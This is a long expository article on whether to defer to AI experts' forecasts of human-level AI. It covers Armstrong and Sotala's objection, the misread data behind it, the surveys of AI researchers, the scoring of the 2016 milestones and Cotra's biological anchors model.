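# Should we defer to AI experts on when advanced AI will arrive? Armstrong and Sotala's objection and the replies

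## The 2012 study, the objection drawn from it and the error in its data

An AI timeline is a forecast of when some level of advanced artificial intelligence will exist, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. Forecasters usually have in mind human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people across the whole range of mental work. A reader who cannot judge the technical arguments may defer to someone who seems qualified, which means adopting that person's forecast because of who made it, without judging the reasons for it. The natural candidates are domain experts, the people who work in AI.

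The best-known objection to deferring to AI experts on when advanced AI will arrive came from Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Their 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reported that experts' dates for human-level AI contradicted one another and looked just like non-experts' dates and old forecasts that had already failed. Four years later Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, found that the comparison with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The 2012 paper also argues from the psychology of expertise, and that argument does not depend on the spreadsheet.

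### The collected forecasts

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. These predictions took different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single "median" year. For a range, he took the midpoint. Where a forecaster gave a year with 50% probability, he took that year, and for a panel he took the answer of its median member. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he kept that date.

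Vaguer phrases required judgement. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a later, cleaned-up copy of the collection, notes that Armstrong's rules could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 expert forecasts with 33 non-expert ones. They counted people with a background in AI research, software or a related field as experts, and journalists, writers and amateurs as non-experts. The expert dates covered the whole chart, and two forecasts were often fifty years apart. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) later measured this spread in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Leaving out dates beyond 2100, they found a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

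The other comparison used the time to AI, the number of years between when a forecast was made and the date it predicted. An old joke is that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away, close enough to make the work matter but too far off for the forecaster to be caught out. The predicted date was 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). The pattern was similar in fifteen forecasts whose dates had already passed, most of them made before the slump in AI research in the eighties and nineties. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which gives little support to another joke, that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

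The samples are small, and Armstrong and Sotala judged the similarity by eye. With groups of 62 and 33, the usual 95% margin of error on the gap between 34% and 39% is about 20 percentage points in either direction, so they could have missed a sizeable real difference. The similarity to failed forecasts is also less damning than it sounds, because people who answer "twenty years" in every decade will be wrong every time but the last.

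### Similarity and accuracy

The study compared the shape of two sets of forecasts. It could not measure their accuracy, because the event they predicted had not happened yet. Armstrong and Sotala conceded that the similarity between them "does not preclude the possibility of experts being more accurate", but took it as a strong hint that both groups arrive at their dates through similar psychological processes.

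Two people's forecasts can look identical on a chart of predicted time to AI even if one person is accurate and the other is not. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030. A researcher who said "fifty years" in 1980 and "twenty years" in 2010 was right both times. A journalist who said "twenty years" in 1980 and "fifty years" in 2010 was thirty years out both times. The chart would show one forecast of twenty years and one of fifty for each of them.

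For forecasts in the form of probabilities, one common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the probabilities given and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on that question if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Armstrong and Sotala could not compute such a score, because they had single years instead of probabilities and no outcome to compare them with. Later tests compared experts directly with the public on questions about nearer events.

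The two groups' predictions may also be alike because journalists take their dates from AI researchers, which would produce agreement however much the researchers know. Under *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, an online post announcing the paper, one commenter recalled many non-experts basing their predictions on what experts had been saying. Another, also familiar with the data, had the opposite impression, that forecasters "very rarely quote or reference each other". Nobody settled the point. In 2015, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* took this possibility into account and rated the likeness, even if real, as only weak evidence against expertise.

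### The argument from the nature of the task

Psychologists have long studied which tasks experts perform well on, and Armstrong and Sotala reproduce a table of the relevant properties, based largely on James Shanteau's work. Experts tend to do well on repetitive tasks with stable material, where they can break the problem into parts, analyse it objectively and find out whether they were right. They tend to do badly on unique tasks with changing material, where they have only subjective analysis and disagree even about what they are looking at. Armstrong and Sotala find one favourable property that clearly applies to AI timelines, which is that everyone expects some error.

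Feedback matters most, because experts learn by guessing, seeing the answer and adjusting. Their performance drops steeply when the answer comes late or never. Someone who forecast in 1985 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010 waited twenty-five years to learn whether that one forecast was right. Forecasters also had no past cases to learn from, because nobody had built such a machine.

People listen to experts because training and experience are supposed to give them insight. Armstrong and Sotala reason that if others with the same training and experience reach the opposite conclusion, the insight can't come from that background, and a layperson has no special skill in picking the right expert. This argument is persuasive about individual experts but less so about groups. AI Impacts noted that a spread of a century shows that many individual forecasts are badly wrong, but that the whole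 distribution may still be informative. If a hundred forecasts are spread evenly from 2020 to 2120, most must miss by decades, but their median may still be close.

Armstrong and Sotala also separate "grind", progress that comes from enough people working for long enough, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable, and their model case is Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Their example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that had not been proved. They asked how anyone would estimate when a proof would come. In many AI timelines, the forecaster extends a hardware trend until computers match some property of the brain and then adds "hence AI". This treats the whole problem as grind, usually without an argument that no new insight is needed.

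The table applies to how an expert goes about the task as well as to the field, so it counts against some expert forecasts more than others. A forecaster can split the problem into parts, or make interim predictions and see how they turn out. Where unaided judgement fails, experts can often do better by spelling out their criteria, building a simple model from them and using its answer. Armstrong and Sotala therefore advise readers to look out for experts who present their findings as a model.

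Their favoured example was whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer, because its proponents had broken the route into steps. In *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk about the work, Armstrong (2012) showed simulations by his colleague Anders Sandberg of when emulation might arrive, with the probability spread over the entire century. That was the best timeline forecast Armstrong knew of, and he thought most others should be at least as uncertain.

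### The objection in premises

Put together, the data and the psychology yield an objection to deferring to AI experts:

1. Experts forecast well only on certain kinds of task, and dating the arrival of human-level AI is not one of them: it offers no feedback, it happens once, and experts disagree about it.
2. Experts' recorded forecasts of human-level AI look the same as those of non-experts.
3. If experts knew something about the date that non-experts did not, their forecasts would look different.
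4. A person should adopt a forecast because of who made it only if there is reason to think that forecaster more accurate than others.
5. So nobody should adopt an AI timeline because an AI expert holds it.

The premises form two arguments for the conclusion. One uses premise 1, about the task, and the other uses premises 2 and 3, about the data. Both also need premise 4.

Armstrong came close to the conclusion in the talk when he said "Your guess is probably as good as an expert's", but he added "which is bad." In the paper, he and Sotala had stressed that every weakness of expert opinion also applies to lay opinion, which we had no reason to trust in the first place. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues went further and wrote that non-experts "should not confidently reject expert judgement out of hand". The objection therefore removes a reason for trusting experts without giving us a reason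 to trust anyone else.

The objection also gives no reason to think AI will come later than experts expect. When an audience member asked whether more uncertainty meant a later arrival, Armstrong replied that uncertainty should grow "in both directions", since a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow, and gave an 80% range of 5 to 100 years. Someone who had expected AI around 2040 and accepted the argument would have to take both 2020 and 2090 more seriously. Uncertainty about dates can even be a reason to act sooner. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, MIRI treats the timing of superintelligence as very hard to predict and infers that policymakers who want to prevent it must act before they know how much time is left.

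In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim that expert and lay forecasts were alike, and called the collected forecasts "little better than random guesses". Luke Muehlhauser, then studying AI timelines for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, included the claim in a list of common complaints about AI forecasts in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (October 2015). He did not find the complaints compelling as stated and thought expert judgement carried some information. But he concluded that only very wide intervals were appropriate "for experts and laypeople alike", and put his own 70% interval at roughly 10 to 120 years.

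### The misread column

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noted that the study compared experts with non-experts, but its public spreadsheet had no column separating the two. It had eight columns recording how each forecaster had reached the prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". Of the forecasts, 62 had the "expert authority" mark and 33 did not, the same figures that the paper gives for experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that the study must have used this column to separate the two groups, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

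The mark describes the method behind a forecast, and experts use many methods. As far as Grace could reconstruct, a forecast was marked if an expert relied on intuition and gave no further reasons, or if a non-expert relied on expert opinion. It was left unmarked if an expert argued from a model, or if a non-expert used anything other than expert opinion. The study's "expert" forecasts were therefore a mix of experts' unexplained intuitions and non-experts' forecasts based on expert opinion, while its "non-expert" forecasts included some by AI researchers who gave reasons.

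Five people are counted as both experts and non-experts: the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, the mathematician I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Their duplicate entries make up a little over a tenth of the data. Grace thought other people were misclassified. The AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were not marked as experts, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach were.

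Grace counted only about ten obviously dubious entries among the 95, and another thirty that were dubious for other reasons, so the marked group did lean towards real experts. The comparison is still unreliable, because mixing two groups makes them look more alike, and so the error made the study's reported result more likely. The data did show, by accident, that forecasts resting on bare expert authority resemble those resting on something else. Grace gave this finding little weight, because whether a person mentions reasons on a given occasion seems close to chance.

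Muehlhauser removed the phrase about experts and novices from his page in July 2016, and more recent sceptics have argued without it. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, reviewed forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The review argues that each group of experts has its own weaknesses and concludes that the forecasts "neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still cites Armstrong and Sotala, but for the clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years, and it notes that the dataset was limited.

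### The forecasts sorted again

Grace did not have time to repeat the analysis with proper labels, but AI Impacts had already sorted its own copy of the collection by occupation. It first cut the 95 forecasts to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results that had been counted as single forecasts, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. Paul Christiano, who worked on the project with Grace, then quickly divided the forecasters into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. For each forecast, the team recorded the earliest year by which the person's statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not to exist.

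The medians below come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. The shares in the last two columns come from a new analysis by Armstrong, which Grace published with the correction.

| Group | Forecasts since 2000 | Median year named since 2000 | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
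| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions no longer look alike. Those of AGI researchers and other AI researchers are 18 years apart, and those of futurists and the "others" are 70 years apart. Armstrong still saw a tendency to name dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the "others". That range is wider than the one in the 2012 paper, so the new shares are not directly comparable with the old 34% and 39%.

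All of this rests on a small number of people who chose to make public predictions, many of them from the same few circles. Armstrong's percentages seem to include forecasts from before 2000 and fit counts of 7 in 13, 6 in 22, 7 in 15 and 1 in 8, which would make the 13% for "others" a single forecast. The contrast between experts and non-experts also depends on who counts as a non-expert, because the futurists gave the earliest dates and the "others" the latest. In a survey reported in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), both experts and non-experts estimated when machines would be able to do most human professions. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the non-experts' median was 2039, much earlier than the experts', whereas in the table the "others" gave later dates than the AI researchers.

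Premise 2, that expert and lay forecasts look the same, has lost its support. Premise 3, that knowledge would make expert forecasts look different, was doubtful even before the error was found, because laypeople may copy experts. But weakening these two premises does not show that experts are more accurate. A year before the correction, Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered three explanations for why AGI researchers give earlier dates than their colleagues. The only one that gives a reason to defer to them is that they are closer to the work and see something that others have yet to learn. They may instead be overoptimistic about their own projects, as people generally are. Or optimists may have been more likely to choose the field in the first place, in which case AGI researchers would give earlier dates even if everyone in AI were equally well informed.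 Grace found that each explanation would produce roughly the curves in the data, and could not tell them apart.

Premise 1, about the nature of the task, is as well supported now as it was in 2012. Muehlhauser still listed the table of task properties among his reasons for doubt after he cut the claim about novices. But the premise is inferred from other fields and doesn't include an estimate of how inaccurate forecasts are in such cases. In 2015 the AI Impacts team said they had not investigated that, or whether AI is such a case. By Armstrong and Sotala's account, the premise also counts most against researchers who name a year from intuition, and less against those who set out a model that others can examine in detail.

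## Who was asked: Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasts and the surveys of AI researchers

Critics of expert timelines also argue that researchers have promised human-level AI since the 1950s and it has never come, so today's forecasts are probably too early as well. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) examined the field's record of forecasts for Open Philanthropy. He read or skimmed several histories of AI, tracked down the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context, and considered how he would have reacted to them at the time.

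### What the early researchers predicted

Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference where the field began, and 1973. Some forecasts from this period were indeed optimistic. In 1959 I. J. Good guessed that if a useful artificial brain came within a hundred years, it would take about twenty, and by 1970 he had moved his date to around 1994. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

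Other famous quotations are less reliable. In a 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelt the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could roam the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

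The denial does not show that Minsky was a cautious forecaster. He later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years. But the earliest such remark by McCarthy that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977, after the early optimism had collapsed.

Muehlhauser also doubts that Herbert Simon was predicting human-level AI when he wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This correction is weaker than the one about Darrach, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them.

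After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The AI boom of the early 1980s mostly involved expert systems, programs that captured specialists' decisions on a narrow task, such as configuring orders for new computers. MIRI's collectors found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Hans Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other, and both men extrapolated the growth of computing power. AI researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where senior figures warned their colleagues against overselling.

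Muehlhauser then sorted the 65 forecasts in AI Impacts' cleaned-up collection and found that 46 came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, and a close-knit set of futurists, who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, made 18. The other 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, held in 2011 and 2012 with a mixed group that included a historian and a neurobiologist. Most of those interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created, and one of the futurists had co-founded MIRI. The collection therefore still reflects a small social world, and collectors who moved in other circles, such as the machine learning community, might have found quite different forecasts.

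### What the history answers

Muehlhauser's evidence undermines an assumption behind the argument from the record, that AI experts as a group have been too optimistic since the field began. The loudest optimism came from a few people over about seventeen years, most early papers included no view on how fast the field would progress, and researchers who had seen the first predictions fail became more careful. Past over-optimism is therefore weak evidence that researchers are too optimistic now.

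This does not justify deference, because Good's and Minsky's dates still passed without human-level AI, and someone who had deferred to them in the 1960s would have been decades out. Other experts gave better guidance. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suspected that tasks like translation would need a different kind of computer, and thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In 1961 McCarthy and Minsky argued their case to John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, who had opened his lecture by saying that he was no expert on computers. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the field's methods that Muehlhauser judged largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

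Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed the hype if he had spent under 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of serious study, he thinks his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce. The shorter inquiry is close to deference, while the longer one would have involved judging the arguments himself. He admits that hindsight may bias this guess, but if the guess is right, the early history favours examining the arguments over trusting the most prominent researchers.

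On his companion page, *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser answers the title question with "Very little", which is why his 70% interval was so wide. He had also noticed in conversation that when he seemed to persuade people on one part of their case, such as the significance of past failed forecasts, their overall forecast date rarely changed. He suspected that their stated reasons had not produced their dates, and that the same might be true of his own.

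### From volunteered forecasts to surveys

People choose whether to publish a date for human-level AI, and optimists may be keener to do so. In a survey, researchers define a population and ask everyone they sample from it the same question. This gives a better picture of what experts as a group believe, though it does not make their answers accurate.

The earliest known survey of this kind dates from 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie collected answers from 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. Muehlhauser notes that Michie does not seem to have asked how confident they were.

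Michie's respondents were far more cautious than the famous quotations from the same period, and the largest group chose the longest option. But the first two periods ended in 1992 and 2022 without such a machine, so nearly three in five respondents predicted it too early. The typical expert in 1972 was too optimistic, though much less so than Minsky.

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. Of the later surveys, he thought only Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited living researchers had a properly chosen sample of AI scientists. Its median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050. Muehlhauser wanted someone to repeat such a survey every three to five years with a larger sample.

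### The AI Impacts surveys

*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) describes the first survey in a new series, which Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran with three collaborators. They invited everyone who had published the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the later rounds, from 2022 and 2023. In 2022 the team invited a random half of the authors at the same two conferences. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and paid each participant $50.

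All three surveys asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, to consider what would be feasible whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A smaller random group was asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

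| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance in five years, 50% in twenty and 90% in fifty. The team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves:

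F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone arriving within t years, and n is the number of respondents. The dates in the table are the years in which the average, F(t), reaches 10% or 50%. Suppose three respondents give HLMI by 2040 probabilities of 90%, 40% and 20%. The mean is 50%, so the table would give 2040 as the 50% date, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later. Using the median probability, which is 40% for 2040, would give a later date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) rates the choice between mean and median as having a large effect on the results, but expresses very little confidence that the median is better.

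The year by which respondents gave HLMI an even chance barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although the equivalent date for FAOL became 26 years later. Between the 2022 survey and the next, little more than a year apart, the HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval. The dates for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average. The change in who was invited explains almost none of the HLMI shift, since respondents from the added venues gave nearly the same date as the others. Respondents had evidently learned something, and forecasters should revise their dates when events surprise them. But a shift this large also shows that the evidence available in 2022 did little to settle the HLMI date.

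Grace ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods described the results as "coming soon", so the 2023 round is the latest with published forecasts. In June 2026, LEAP, a newer panel of experts and skilled forecasters, gave a median date of 2050 for its own definition of AGI, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026).

### One question, several answers

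In 2023 respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL an even chance of arriving by 2116, 69 years later. The two questions describe nearly the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to reflect differences between the two groups of researchers.

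Grace and colleagues do not know why the FAOL date is later than the HLMI date. One possible reason is that only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Another is that, before the FAOL question, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking of hard cases may have led them to give later dates. If so, the HLMI respondents may have overlooked those cases, and the later date might be the better considered one. People asked about "all occupations" may also picture something slower than the definition describes.

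A subtler change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI by a given year. A consistent forecaster would give the same curve either way. In 2023, those who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it at 2057.

Differences in definition, by contrast, can have surprisingly little effect. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 and asked when machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. Although this is easier than doing every task, respondents gave it an even chance of happening by 2060, within a year of the dates from the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys. They seem to have had a general idea of human-level AI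 in mind and paid limited attention to the exact definition.

The usual defence of surveys is that the average of many poor guesses can be good, because errors that point in different directions cancel out. But averaging can't remove an error that a question's wording causes in most respondents, however many people are surveyed. Anyone who wants to adopt the experts' date from 2023 has to choose between 2040, 2047, 2057 and 2116, and so needs their own view about which question was better.

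### Who answered

The surveys had response rates of 15 to 21%, and the researchers who responded may have held unusual views. Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague about the survey's content to reduce this risk. For the 2023 round, they also compared samples of people who had and had not responded. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Most of the traits they compared had no significant association with the HLMI answers, so correcting for them would probably change the date little. Respondents and non-respondents could still differ in opinion in ways unrelated to any trait the team could look up.

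Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This eases the worry about bias, since enthusiasts and campaigners did not dominate the sample, but it also weakens the case for deferring to the result. Grace and colleagues themselves describe the respondents as experts in AI research who may lack skill in forecasting.

A differently chosen sample can give a very different date. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community. Their early date may reflect better information or self-selection. Grace found the same ambiguity among AGI researchers in 2015.

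The clearest division within the AI Impacts samples is by region. In all three surveys, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, and in 2023 their date was 11 years earlier than that of everyone else combined. Nobody has shown that either group has better information about AI, so the gap looks more like a difference in outlook. Years in the field and number of citations had no significant effect on the date. The groups in that comparison had only 36 to 65 members each, and people who give the same dates can still differ in accuracy, but nothing in the surveys suggests that a reader would get a different date by deferring only to the most experienced.

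### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing simple computer code, and the predicted dates for some have passed. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met and estimated that the experts had expected about nine.

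The experts' Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time and about 0.33 for picking probabilities at random. The experts also had the general pace about right on these questions. Levermore tested this by changing how long they expected milestones to take. If they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, their score would have worsened to 0.27, and if they had expected each to take two-thirds as long, it would have worsened to 0.29.

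Their probabilities were also roughly well calibrated. None of the four milestones they gave less than a 10% chance had happened. Six of the twenty they gave 10 to 49% had happened, along with three of the seven they gave 50 to 89% and the one they gave 90%, which was winning the World Series of Poker.

The experts did less well at telling which milestones would come first. If their forecasts are shuffled at random among the milestones, the average score over all possible shuffles, calculated from Levermore's table, is about 0.27. Levermore reported 0.31, but that came from a single shuffle and makes the experts seem to have known more about the order than they did. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance, which matches the experts' overall expectation of nine in 32, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts' 0.21. Levermore's method puts the experts at some disadvantage because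 it rounds most of their probabilities down, but their knowledge of the separate areas of AI added little to a good guess about the overall pace.

AI reached several language and coding milestones sooner than the experts had forecast. They had given an even chance that within ten years it would write simple Python code, transcribe speech as well as a person and answer open-ended factual questions, and Levermore counted all three as met in under seven. Progress in games and robotics was slower than forecast. The experts had expected machines to beat the best human players at Angry Birds within four years and at StarCraft within five, and to fold laundry as well as a shop worker in five and a half, but Levermore counted none of these as met.

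These verdicts involve judgement, because the survey asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it chose to, and outsiders know only what laboratories have disclosed. When Levermore changed the verdict on two milestones, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. With 32 questions, a few such changes could erase the experts' lead over someone who always answers 50%.

Levermore concluded that the result should move sceptics slightly towards trusting the experts' longer timelines, but warned that accuracy over six years may not carry over to several decades. There is little other evidence on whether it does. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them, because the forecasts were often vague, rarely came with probabilities and usually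 had no simple baseline for comparison. The 2016 milestones avoid most of these faults, so they are a better test than almost anything in the older record, though over a shorter period.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a different set of forecasts with AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, though critics usually accuse them of overestimating it. Their forecasts were still more accurate than those of the general public and of superforecasters, who are generalists with the best records on geopolitical questions.

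## Forecasting from a model: Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

Survey respondents give a date without the reasoning behind it, so readers can only accept or reject it whole. When Muehlhauser reviewed AI timelines in 2016, he found virtually no forecaster who had given enough detail for others to dispute a particular number. Armstrong and Sotala had advised readers to look for an explicit model, which lets them inspect each assumption, replace the ones they reject and see how far the date moves. Readers can also update a single input when new measurements come in. Those who have checked the inputs are no longer relying on the forecaster's authority, so the objection to deference might not apply.

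The best-known models in 2016 extended hardware trends until computers matched the brain. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy was inclined to place "very little weight" on this method. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many factors of ten, and the resulting dates ran from about 2019 to 2087. Most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. But every allowance he had seen for the difficulty of software looked like a guess, and he saw no clear way to extrapolate progress in algorithms. The dates agreed with expert opinion, but many experts had probably known of the extrapolations for years.

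Four years later, Cotra (2020) tried to produce a better forecast for the same organisation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The draft is over 200 pages long with its appendices, and Epoch AI thought it had probably greatly influenced the views of many AI safety researchers.

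### How much computation

Cotra first asked how many FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer) it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knows the answer, so she used six biological quantities as anchors and adjusted each for how well engineers do compared with nature.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because AI systems need far more examples than people do. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons, which is about 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ FLOP.

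Three more anchors assume a neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as the brain. For these Cotra used a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the network does per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. K × P^α is the number of training examples it needs, with α at about 0.8, so larger networks need more examples. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to measure how well the network did. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second, while learning to run a company might have a horizon of years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long ranges. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome.

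| Anchor | Typical horizon | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | not used | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | not used | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | – | 10% |

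Cotra adjusted the medians to account for the fact that no one had yet built transformative AI. The largest training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra reasoned that if that amount or slightly more were enough, some company would already have built a transformative system. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ and gave less probability to values up to 10²⁷. This raised the median for the lifetime anchor from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

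### From computation to a date

Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year t in which

R(t) ≤ S(t) × D(t)

R(t) is the FLOP required with that year's algorithms, S(t) is what the biggest spender will pay for one training run, and D(t) is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Cotra treated affordability as a stand-in for arrival. Since each anchor gives a spread of possible requirements, the full model computes the chance that each has become affordable and adds them up by weight:

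P(affordable by t) = Σ wᵢ × P(Rᵢ(t) ≤ S(t) × D(t))

The last row of the table adds nothing to this sum, because Cotra assumed that if the requirement exceeds every anchor, transformative AI will not arrive this century.

For the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for training every two years, up to a thousandfold reduction. A training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that budget would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which would grow by 3% a year. A dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that amount would double every two and a half years.

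| Year | FLOP required | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10³³ | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2035 | 2 × 10³² | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | $181 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
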